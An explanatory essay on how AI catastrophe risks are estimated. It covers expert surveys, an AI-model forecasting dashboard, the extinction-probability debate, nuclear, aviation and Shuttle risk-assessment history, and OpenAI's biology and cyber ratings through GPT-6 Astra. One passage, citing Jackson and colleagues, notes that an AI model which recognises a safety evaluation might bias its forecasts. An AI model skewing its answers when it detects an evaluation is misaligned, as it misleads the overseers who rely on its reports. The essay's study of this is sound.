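Broad surveys ask about AI as a whole, and their results can seem to contradict each other. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, showing them the group's answers and reasons between rounds. For each of 24 types of risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% probability of causing catastrophic harm within five years.

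The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, and asked it about catastrophe in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' figure for an AI catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030. The two surveys used the word very differently:

| | MIT and Queensland study | Forecasting Research Institute panel |
|---|---|---|
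| What counts as a catastrophe | over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to democracy, rights or privacy | over 10% of people die within five years |
| Probability by 2030 | 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks; highest 21.5% | 0.3% for all AI risks |
| Average used | mean | median |

Ten percent of humanity is more than 800 million people, so the institute's limit for deaths is over 800 times as high as the MIT study's. The MIT study's financial limit is also much easier to reach. The researchers raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage every year, which suggests that losses spread over many incidents count. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. AI accounts for only part of these losses, but five such years would pass $100 billion without any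 single disaster.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also asked its panel about a much lower threshold of harm, and reports a median probability of 62% that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts give a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, roughly 50 times the panel's figure for the deaths of a tenth of humanity. Changing the definition of the event can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between the surveys.

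It probably does not explain the whole gap, however. The 16% covers every kind of AI risk, with a threshold of only 50 deaths, whereas the MIT experts gave 21.5% to a single risk, AI with dangerous capabilities, with a threshold of a million deaths. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one, however strongly the risks are linked. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are likely to be linked.

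Some of the remaining difference may come from the type of average used. If nine experts answer 1% and a tenth answers 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%. Participants in the MIT study also rated only the risks they knew about, and each risk was rated by 34 to 163 experts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts. Much of the difference could also come from the harms to democracy and privacy, which the institute did not ask about. The published averages do not show how many experts had each kind of harm in mind.

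Experts on the institute's panel also forecast risk under different speeds of AI progress. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 0.08% if AI remains a capable assistant that year, and 1% if it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These separate forecasts make the 0.3% more useful, since a reader who expects rapid progress can use the 1% instead.

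AI experts' overall estimate has changed little since 2022. In the institute's tournament that year, which Hadshar and the institute later summarised, AI experts gave a 0.35% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030, using the same threshold of 10% of humanity. Superforecasters gave 0.01%. The experts' 0.3% from 2026 covers about half as much time, so it implies a yearly risk about 60% higher. That increase is modest given how much AI improved in those four years, though the panels had different members.

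### A weekly forecast by AI models

Human panels take months to organise, and their members get tired of answering. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the system runs every week. Each model searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The dashboard shows each model's answer and the median.

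At launch the forecasters were the four highest-scoring eligible models on a general index of AI capability, with no more than one from each model family: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. On 10 September they gave these median probabilities that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity:

| Period | AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | not given |
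| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models' risk estimates rise steeply over time. Almost none of the estimated risk before 2031 falls in the first year. The rest averages about 0.14% a year, or about 14 times the first-year figure. For 2050, the estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). This fivefold spread is small for such a question, but all four models come from OpenAI or Anthropic, and models with similar training may share errors.

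The dashboard also includes conditional forecasts. Each model predicts the top score on the capability index six months ahead, then forecasts the risk if progress is faster than predicted. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own prediction, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose from 0.47% to about 0.67%, a factor of 1.42. A company could apply the same method to a model it is about to release.

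Evidence for the models' accuracy comes mainly from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters. Its questions concern topics such as share prices and sports results, or come from betting and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute warned that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that it had to extrapolate to compare them with newer AI systems.

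Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its other criticism, about market prices, is easy to check. ForecastBench gives AI systems the current market price for some questions, and an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that reliably beat the price it had received. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, concludes that no test of parity has been rigorous enough to rule out chance or leaked answers.

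Even a perfect score on ForecastBench would be weak evidence that the dashboard is accurate. The systems that matched superforecasters were not the dashboard's four models, and no market gives a reliable price for the death of a tenth of humanity. The models can still find published human forecasts when they search the web, including those of the institute's own panel, so agreement between AI and human figures may be partly copying. The dashboard is more useful for tracking weekly changes, provided the institute separates changes in the world from changes in its list of models.

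*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving such forecasts legal force. Forecasting models run by a government or independent agency would get read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. They would estimate the probability of, for example, a biological disaster within one month to a year if a company released its next model. A high enough probability would trigger regulation before anyone had demonstrated a dangerous ability. The forecasting models would have much better information than web searches provide, but the regulator would be relying on probabilities whose accuracy nobody has established for rare disasters.

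### The dispute over extinction probabilities

Forecasts of human extinction attract the most criticism. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. The institute's expert panel put the chance of a less extreme catastrophe over a much longer period at 2%.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) calls it "wildly irresponsible" to publish a probability of existential risk from AI without evidence. Journalists and the public will take a percentage from someone in Hubinger's position as an expert estimate, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold accepts that private probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs. He also thinks warnings about AI are reasonable but don't need a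 number.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) develop this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* by examining the three ways they know of to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents by similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. An astronomer can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often large ones happen, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good track record.

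A forecaster's record shows almost nothing about how well they estimate the probabilities of very rare events. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. If an event with a true probability of one in a million does not happen, a forecaster who said 1% overestimated the risk ten-thousandfold but is penalized only 0.0001 points, compared with 0.25 for one who said 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that someone who never goes below 1% is worse than someone who knows every true probability.

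The forecasts also differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports forecasts from 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on figures that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible.

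Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that everyone who takes a position on AI already relies on a forecast. Even "negligible" is a vague estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and Hickman asks by how much. Hickman worked for Metaculus, a forecasting site, but this argument doesn't require trusting forecasters. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. A government that weighs only expected costs and rejects the safeguard is implicitly treating the disaster's yearly probability as below 0.1%.

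Stating probabilities as numbers also makes mistakes easier to find. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the existential risk estimate to one in a thousand. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Nobody could have found this error if the sceptic had said "very unlikely" before the attack and "more worried" after it.

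Hickman's reply shows that a decision implies a probability, but not that anyone can estimate it well. In the safeguard example, a government only needs to know whether the risk is above or below 0.1%. If credible forecasts run from 1% to 20% a year, buying the safeguard is justified under all of them. If they run from 0.001% to 20%, it is justified under some but not others, and a policy that works across the whole range is attractive. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that such a policy would also have to be good enough if the risk turned out to be high.

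The objection applies less to the surveys on worms and epidemics, because worms have caused billions of dollars of damage before and a trial can measure whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI's progress and its economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record.

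## Whether numerical estimates have served better than ratings

Forecasters can build a track record on share prices or elections within a few years, but not on catastrophes. The case for using numbers instead of ratings for catastrophic risks therefore depends partly on experience in other fields, and on what people want the numbers for.

Numerical estimates could serve better than ratings in several ways. They might be more accurate, so that events given a 1% probability happen about 1% of the time. They might also rank risks more correctly, make mistakes easier to find and correct, or lead to better decisions. Estimates can succeed in one of these ways and fail in another. For example, a team that overestimates every risk tenfold still ranks the risks correctly, even though its totals are wrong.

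Precision is also different from accuracy. A forecast of 3.27% is precise, but if the true probability is 0.1%, it is more than 30 times too high. A range of 0.05% to 5% is much less precise but contains the true value.

### Rounding forecasts into a few categories

The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) rounded 888,328 of its numerical forecasts about world politics as if the forecasters had chosen from a short list of terms, then compared the accuracy of the original and rounded forecasts. One list was the seven-term scale recommended to US intelligence analysts, which resembles the British yardstick.

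Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Superforecasters lost the most accuracy because their small distinctions carried the most information, but other forecasters lost accuracy too. The loss did not depend on extreme probabilities or on questions about the near future.

Rounding forecasts into categories can worsen the Brier score, the squared error introduced earlier, because reporting q when the true probability is p raises the average penalty by (q − p)². Suppose a forecaster correctly gives three events probabilities of 2%, 15% and 30%. A scale with three equal categories would rate them all "low", with a midpoint of about 17%. Using that midpoint for all three raises the average penalty from 0.119 to 0.132, or by 11%. Rounding would not worsen the average score of a forecaster whose figures within a category were pure guesswork.

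The test favored words by giving each term a fixed numerical meaning, whereas real readers would add their own misreadings. But the tournament's questions had answers within months or a few years, and forecasters learned how they had done. The result therefore supports using numbers where people have some skill at forecasting, though it can't show that anyone has such skill for AI catastrophes.

### Reactor safety before 1975

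Nuclear engineers had to estimate the risk of disasters that had not happened. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes how American regulators first did this without numbers. Designers listed "credible" accidents, such as a loss of outside power, and gave the plant safety features to cope with them. They could ignore events that were possible but not credible, such as a meteor strike. Engineers used their judgement to decide which events were credible, and aimed to make a catastrophe "incredible".

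Early attempts to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster failed. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which operated the government's Hanford reactors, proposed working it out from the chain of small failures that would lead to a disaster. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated reactors, published a study of the damage a severe accident could do. Some of the experts it consulted refused to give any probability for such an accident.

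A 1965 update found even worse consequences, so the AEC asked a contractor to put them in context by estimating their probability. The contractor's estimates ranged from one catastrophe in 100 million years to one in 10 quadrillion years, about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The AEC recognised that the figures were far too optimistic and did not publish the update.

In 1972 the AEC began a much larger study under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who recruited him, as worrying, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

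Rasmussen's team used event trees, which trace what could follow an initial failure, and fault trees, which work backwards from a system's failure to the broken parts or human errors that could cause it. These methods let the team use records for a safety system's pumps, pipes and valves to estimate how often the system would fail, even if it had never failed before.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, published the results in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400. WASH-1400 put the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for 100 reactors. It estimated that most melts would kill nobody, and that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteor to kill 1,000 Americans. The stated uncertainty on the probabilities was a factor of five in either direction.

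The operating record was too short to confirm the study's estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Comparable American reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt, but there would have been an 82% chance of that even if the true rate had been one per 1,000 reactor-years, twenty times the estimate.

### The 1979 rejection and Three Mile Island

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group praised the method but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that the study greatly understated its margins of error, partly because data were missing and partly because the study's team could not quantify "common-cause" failures, in which one fault disables several safety systems at once. According to Bartel, the reviewers also found that the study had not dealt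 properly with earthquakes, fires and human error. They thought its summary was much too reassuring.

The NRC accepted these findings in January 1979. In a policy statement circulated by a staff lawyer, also named Lewis (1979), it withdrew support for the study's summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. Chilk (1979), in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, told staff to send out the study only with the critical review attached. But the NRC also supported wider use of the method in its policy statement, and told staff to use the parts of the study where the data were good enough.

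Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps they needed. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and operator error contributed more to the risk than people thought. The accident "destroyed a reactor, but it saved a report", as an NRC history puts it, because official inquiries then called for more risk assessment.

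The study did not predict the accident. Bartel points out that it had analysed a different reactor design and had not identified the operators' specific mistake. One accident is also weak evidence for a ranking. Still, the study had directed attention to the right kind of failure even though its total was in doubt. The old approach started from the worst credible accident, so it was likely to miss small leaks, which matter mainly because they happen more often. Rough frequencies, perhaps given only as bands, might have been enough to reveal their importance.

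### Corrections, new rules and the core-damage benchmark

Later assessments corrected many of the omissions. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 damaged more than 1,600 cables, but WASH-1400 included only a brief analysis of it because time was short. Analysts then built detailed fire models. French researchers found that the risk during shutdown could be comparable to the risk at full power, so the NRC commissioned studies of shutdown risk at two American plants. In each case, analysts could add the missing scenarios to an existing calculation and see how much the total changed.

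The estimates also changed regulations. In a 2016 FAQ, the NRC traces a 1988 rule on surviving a total loss of alternating current power to risk assessments. Other assessments led it to relax rules. For example, it dropped some requirements for controlling combustible gas after calculations showed they would not help in the accidents that mattered most. Relaxing a rule requires more trust in the numbers than adding one, because underestimating a risk could lead the regulator to remove a protection that people need.

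These are good examples of estimates influencing decisions, but they don't show how many accidents the decisions prevented. Touzet and colleagues credit risk management with dramatic safety gains in nuclear power and aviation, and call risk modelling "part of the explanation". But equipment, training and accident investigation also improved over the same decades, and there was no comparison group of reactors whose regulators described risk only in words.

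The NRC was slow to turn its estimates into limits. In *SECY-89-102*, Chilk (1990) called a core-damage probability below one in 10,000 per reactor-year a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". At that rate, 100 reactors would have about a 1% chance each year of at least one core-damage accident. The memorandum also ruled out making such figures licensing requirements because the uncertainties were too large. The NRC (1997) explained that it had originally meant the benchmark for examining regulations in general, not for decisions about individual plants.

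From 1998 the NRC used estimates for individual plants when owners asked to change their licence conditions, but always alongside safety margins and multiple layers of protection. Staff compare the average of an uncertain estimate with the guideline. In one NRC example, a plant's core-damage frequency has a 90% chance of lying between one in a million and one in 10,000 a year, and the average is 2.7 in 100,000. Quoted alone, that average looks precise to two digits, but the 90% range spans a factor of 100.

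### How the reactor estimates compare with accidents

American power reactors had run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years by the mid-2010s, with one core melt of the kind WASH-1400 considered. That rate, about one melt per 4,000 reactor-years, is at the upper end of the study's range. But the record doesn't rule out the study's central estimate of one in 20,000, which would still give an 18% chance of at least one melt in that time.

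The worldwide record looks worse. By 2011, at least five reactor cores had melted (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 3,000 reactor-years. The NRC objects that pooling accidents this way treats all reactors as interchangeable, although designs differ and safety has improved. The objection is fair, but it also applies to WASH-1400, which analysed only two reactors and extended the results to 100.

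The NRC also insists that risk assessments "do not make predictions" and compares them to the odds for a roll of dice, which one roll cannot prove wrong. But enough rolls can show that the odds are wrong, and enough reactor-years can do the same for a risk assessment. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, consider such assessments weakest at estimating the absolute overall risk. They recommend adding statistics on precursors, the less serious events that could have led to core damage. Precursors are more common than accidents, so they provide a check sooner.

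### One failure in a billion flight-hours

In aviation, the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours began with accident records. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, explains that serious accidents from operational and airframe causes had occurred about once per million hours, and that failures of aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of them. That gave one in ten million for all systems together. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

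1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour for each condition

No manufacturer can directly test whether a design meets the permitted failure rate. At that rate, 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would have one failure every 333 years on average. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the reliability of the parts. A separate rule forbids any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic. Touzet and colleagues found the same mixture of fixed requirements and probabilities in all five industries they examined.

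Whether the limit applies also depends on a rating. Engineers first classify how severe a failure would be, and only failures classed as "catastrophic" have to meet the one-in-a-billion limit. Boeing put failures of MCAS, flight-control software on its 737 MAX, in less severe classes because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. Two aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after faulty readings from a single sensor on each triggered the software. The crashes killed 346 people. The numerical limit did not protect them because engineers had put the failures in the wrong severity class, where the limit did not apply.

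### The Space Shuttle

Bartel recounts that NASA used fault trees in the 1960s but moved away from them because the results were so uncertain. For the Shuttle, it relied mainly on categories. A part was "Criticality 1" if its failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. In 1982, NASA assigned to this category the booster joint whose failure later destroyed Challenger, along with hundreds of other parts. The label correctly described how severe a failure would be, but it did not show managers which of those parts was most likely to fail.

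Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident, collected estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle on any one flight. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that they ranged from about one in 100, from working engineers, to one in 100,000, from managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose one.

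Feynman could compare these estimates with a range safety officer's study of nearly 2,900 rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about one in 25. He thought that special care might reduce this to below one in 100, but that one in 1,000 was probably not achievable. NASA had argued that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether NASA meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

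Two shuttles were lost in 135 flights, Challenger on the 25th and Columbia in 2003. If the risk had been a constant one in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%. At the managers' one in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. The engineers' estimate was much closer, and the managers' shows that a number can be worse than an honest rating of "high". But because both groups had given numbers, Feynman could show after the Challenger accident that they disagreed by a factor of 1,000.

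After Challenger, NASA commissioned probabilistic assessments. One from 1995 gave a median risk of about one in 145 per flight, close to the engineers' view. In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck had estimated that the heat-shield tiles accounted for about 10% of the risk of losing a Shuttle, and that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of that tile-related risk. Maintenance crews could use these estimates to decide which tiles to inspect most carefully, whereas giving every tile the same top rating would not have helped them prioritize.

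Better estimates did not prevent the second loss. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had included insulation debris from the fuel tank as a cause of tile damage. In 2003 a piece of this insulation broke a panel on the front edge of Columbia's wing, a different part of the heat shield, and managers decided during the flight that the impact was not dangerous. NASA's assessors later calculated that the risk was about one in 10 on the earliest flights, far higher than even NASA's engineers had estimated, and one in 90 at the end of the programme.

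### Testing estimates of AI risk

AI developers can use these methods, but they lack comparable records. Rasmussen's team had failure rates for valves, and Feynman had data from thousands of rocket launches. A September 2026 workshop paper by Jackson, Raman and colleagues lists the obstacles to validating AI risk models: the catastrophes have not happened, and records of near misses are poor. Waiting for enough disasters to test a model would defeat its purpose.

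Backtesting, which compares a model's results with past events, is more practical for cybercrime, but Jackson and colleagues report that estimates of damage vary widely between sources. Suppose published figures for last year's losses from one type of attack range from $40 million to $400 million. A model that estimated $100 million and one that estimated $300 million would both pass the test.

Even accurate totals would not show how much of the damage AI caused. Databases of software flaws typically do not record whether AI helped to find or exploit a flaw. As more attackers use AI, researchers will also find it harder to observe what attackers achieve without it for comparison, and may have to rely on experiments with recruited participants.

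AI systems also change faster than reactors. A nuclear engineer can use decades of data on a pump, but data on how criminals used last year's AI may not apply to this year's. Defenders change their methods too. Workshop participants generally wanted developers to update a risk model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, not only on fixed dates. They doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep up.

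Estimates of total risk are incomplete because the ways AI can fail are open-ended. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods give only a lower bound, because they cover a few selected scenarios. A lower bound can show that a risk is unacceptable, but not that it is acceptable. Adding detail may not help if the data for each new factor are weak, because each uncertain factor widens the range of the estimate, as happens with long pathways to harm.

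Researchers can still test parts of a model. If experts assume that AI doubles novices' success rate at one step, a randomised trial can check that assumption, as the laboratory trial with novices did for virus-making. Sensitivity analysis, in which a modeller changes one input at a time, shows which assumptions most affect the result. Researchers can also check whether the same factors matter most when different experts supply the inputs. Agreement would show that the model is stable, though it could still be wrong.

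Jackson and colleagues call using AI models as forecasters circular, because the systems making the estimates are of the same kind as those being assessed. A model that recognises a safety evaluation might bias its answers.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to check than forecasts of harm. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of capability forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

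Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that the top score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, would be 32% by the end of 2026. AI models reached 94% by September.

This is a poor record for the forecasters whom risk surveys rely on, but the mistakes were not independent, since one wrong assumption about the speed of progress would produce errors on many questions at once. Fast progress on tests also does not always mean more harm. Most forecasters expected AI to help novices in the virus laboratory trial, and they overestimated its effect. Multiplying every risk estimate by the same amount would therefore be the wrong way to correct for Todd's findings.

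The findings support using conditional forecasts, which separately estimate the chance that a dangerous ability appears and the danger if it does. The record on AI progress can be used to correct the first estimate but not the second. Because the forecasters had given numbers and dates, Todd could at least measure how far off they were and in which direction.

### Benefits that do not require proven accuracy

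If reviewers can follow a calculation, they can correct it even when nobody can check its total, as with Righetti's model of bioterrorism. Harold Lewis's group found WASH-1400 so unclear that readers had great difficulty tracing its reasoning, which hampered outside review. A company that published "0.4%" without its assumptions would give critics less to examine than one that published "High" with detailed reasons.

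Jackson and colleagues propose listing each assumption in a risk model, with the evidence for it and the level of confidence in it. Staff could then see which estimates to revise when, for example, an AI agent carries out a kind of attack that the risk model treated as impossible. Companies could keep such a list for ratings too, but with numerical estimates they could also calculate the effect of each revision.

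Risk models may compare options reliably even when their estimates of total damage are unreliable. Suppose one model estimates yearly damage at $50 million and another at $500 million, but in both, better phishing filters would prevent more damage than faster software updates. A company could reasonably start with the filters. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement on the ranking of options may matter more for decisions than the absolute figures. This agreement is most convincing when the models use different assumptions, because two models that omit the same scenario could produce the same wrong ranking.

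Specific loss estimates can also help with preparation. The US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. An insurer could use the loss estimate to decide how much money to hold in reserve, even if nobody agreed on how likely the attack was.

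Comparing a risk with an absolute limit requires much more accuracy. If the limit is one in 10,000 a year and an estimate of one in 20,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten, the true risk could be five times the limit. If the estimate were one in 10 million, the same error would still leave the true risk well below the limit. An AI developer would also have to show that scenarios missing from the risk model could not raise the total above the limit, and that the stated uncertainty was not too small, as it was in WASH-1400.

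## How ratings and estimates follow gradual change in capability

Ratings and estimates also have to keep up as AI models improve. Suppose the expected harm from a company's models starts at $1 million a year and doubles every six months, and the company raises their rating from Medium to High at $100 million (the figures are invented):

| Time | Expected harm per year | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1 million | Medium |
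| 1 year | $4 million | Medium |
| 2 years | $16 million | Medium |
| 3 years | $64 million | Medium |
| 3.5 years | $128 million | High |

Reaching $100 million takes 6.6 doublings, or 3.3 years. The rating stays at Medium while the risk grows a hundredfold. Then it changes abruptly, although the risk is still growing at the same rate.

An estimate in dollars can also fail to show the growth. If an analyst's figure could be ten times too high or too low, an estimate of $1 million has a range of $100,000 to $10 million. Six months later, the estimate is $2 million and the range is $200,000 to $20 million. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the analyst can't use them to confirm that the risk has doubled. They stop overlapping only after a hundredfold rise, which again takes 3.3 years. Even a less strict statistical test would require a 26-fold rise, or about 2.3 years, if each range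 is 90% likely to contain the true value and the errors are independent.

The analyst can track change much better by running the same risk model each time. If the model assumes five times too many attackers, it will give $5 million and then $10 million when the true figures are $1 million and $2 million, but it will still show the doubling correctly. A doubling is large enough to detect if errors that vary between runs stay within a factor of 1.5.

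This works only if the remaining errors stay constant, and in SaferAI's cyber models they may not. Murray and colleagues found that AI-simulated experts gave lower estimates than human experts, and that the gap grew as the tasks got harder. Suppose the simulated experts' figures are three times too low for an AI that can solve easy tasks and ten times too low for one that can solve hard tasks. If the true risk rises tenfold between the two, the estimated risk rises only threefold.

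### OpenAI's ratings from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model, so outsiders can follow its ratings over time. These ratings can usefully be compared with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale of general ability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* is the source for Astra's score. The 2024 biology ratings also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear threats.

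| Model | Date | Biology | Cybersecurity | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Low | Low | 129 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Medium | Low | 136 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Medium | Low | 143 |
| o3 | April 2025 | below High | below High | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | High | below High | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | High | below High | 153 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | High | High | 156 |
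| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | High | High | 161 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | High | Critical | 166 |

Models with the same rating could have very different test scores. According to their system cards, GPT-4o solved 1% of OpenAI's professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, o1 solved 13% and o3-mini, from January 2025, solved 21%. All three were rated Low for cybersecurity. Deep research, a tool for long web investigations that OpenAI released in February 2025, solved 42% and was rated Medium. Two months later o3 solved 59%, but by then OpenAI had abolished the Medium rating. OpenAI changed the set-up of the exercises between models, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but they still show a steady increase, during which the rating rose only once.

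System cards sometimes gave more warning in their text than in their ratings. OpenAI rated deep research Medium for biology, the same as o1-preview, but wrote in the deep research system card that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In June 2025 OpenAI outlined the safeguards it was preparing for models at the High level, and in July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as its first High model in biology.

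A careful reader therefore had five months' notice, but could not have known in February whether "on the cusp" meant two months or two years. The o3 card used the same phrase in April, so readers could not tell from it whether models had moved closer to the threshold. A forecast such as "a 70% chance that we release a High model this year" would have been just as easy to write, and readers could have checked it.

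OpenAI's cyber ratings rose faster than its biology ratings. OpenAI dates its first model with a High cyber rating to February 2026, and Astra's Critical rating followed seven months later, on 1 September. Biology had been at High for 14 months when OpenAI released Astra. Both fields use the same names for the levels, but the names don't show how far apart the levels are.

### The step from Sol to Astra

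The rating changed from High to Critical between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released eight weeks apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and several outside testers report results for both models.

| Test | What it measures | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | Breaking into a simulated company network | never succeeded | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploiting flaws in software like OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
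| FrontierCyber | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carrying out long attacks | 27% | 59% |
| SRE-Bench | Working out how a program functions without its source code (best of four tries) | 69% | 99% |
| AAV Capsid Packaging | Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Epoch index | General ability | 162 | 166 |

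Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, in line with the earlier trend. Since September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the earlier models that did not reason step by step before answering. Epoch AI extended this trend from models released up to June 2026, which gives an estimate of 165.3 for the day of Astra's release, with a 90% range of 162 to 171.

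The index can hide a sharp rise in one field because it combines many fields. Lee also calculated separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A company that used the general index to decide when to retest for cyber abilities would have had no special reason to worry about Astra.

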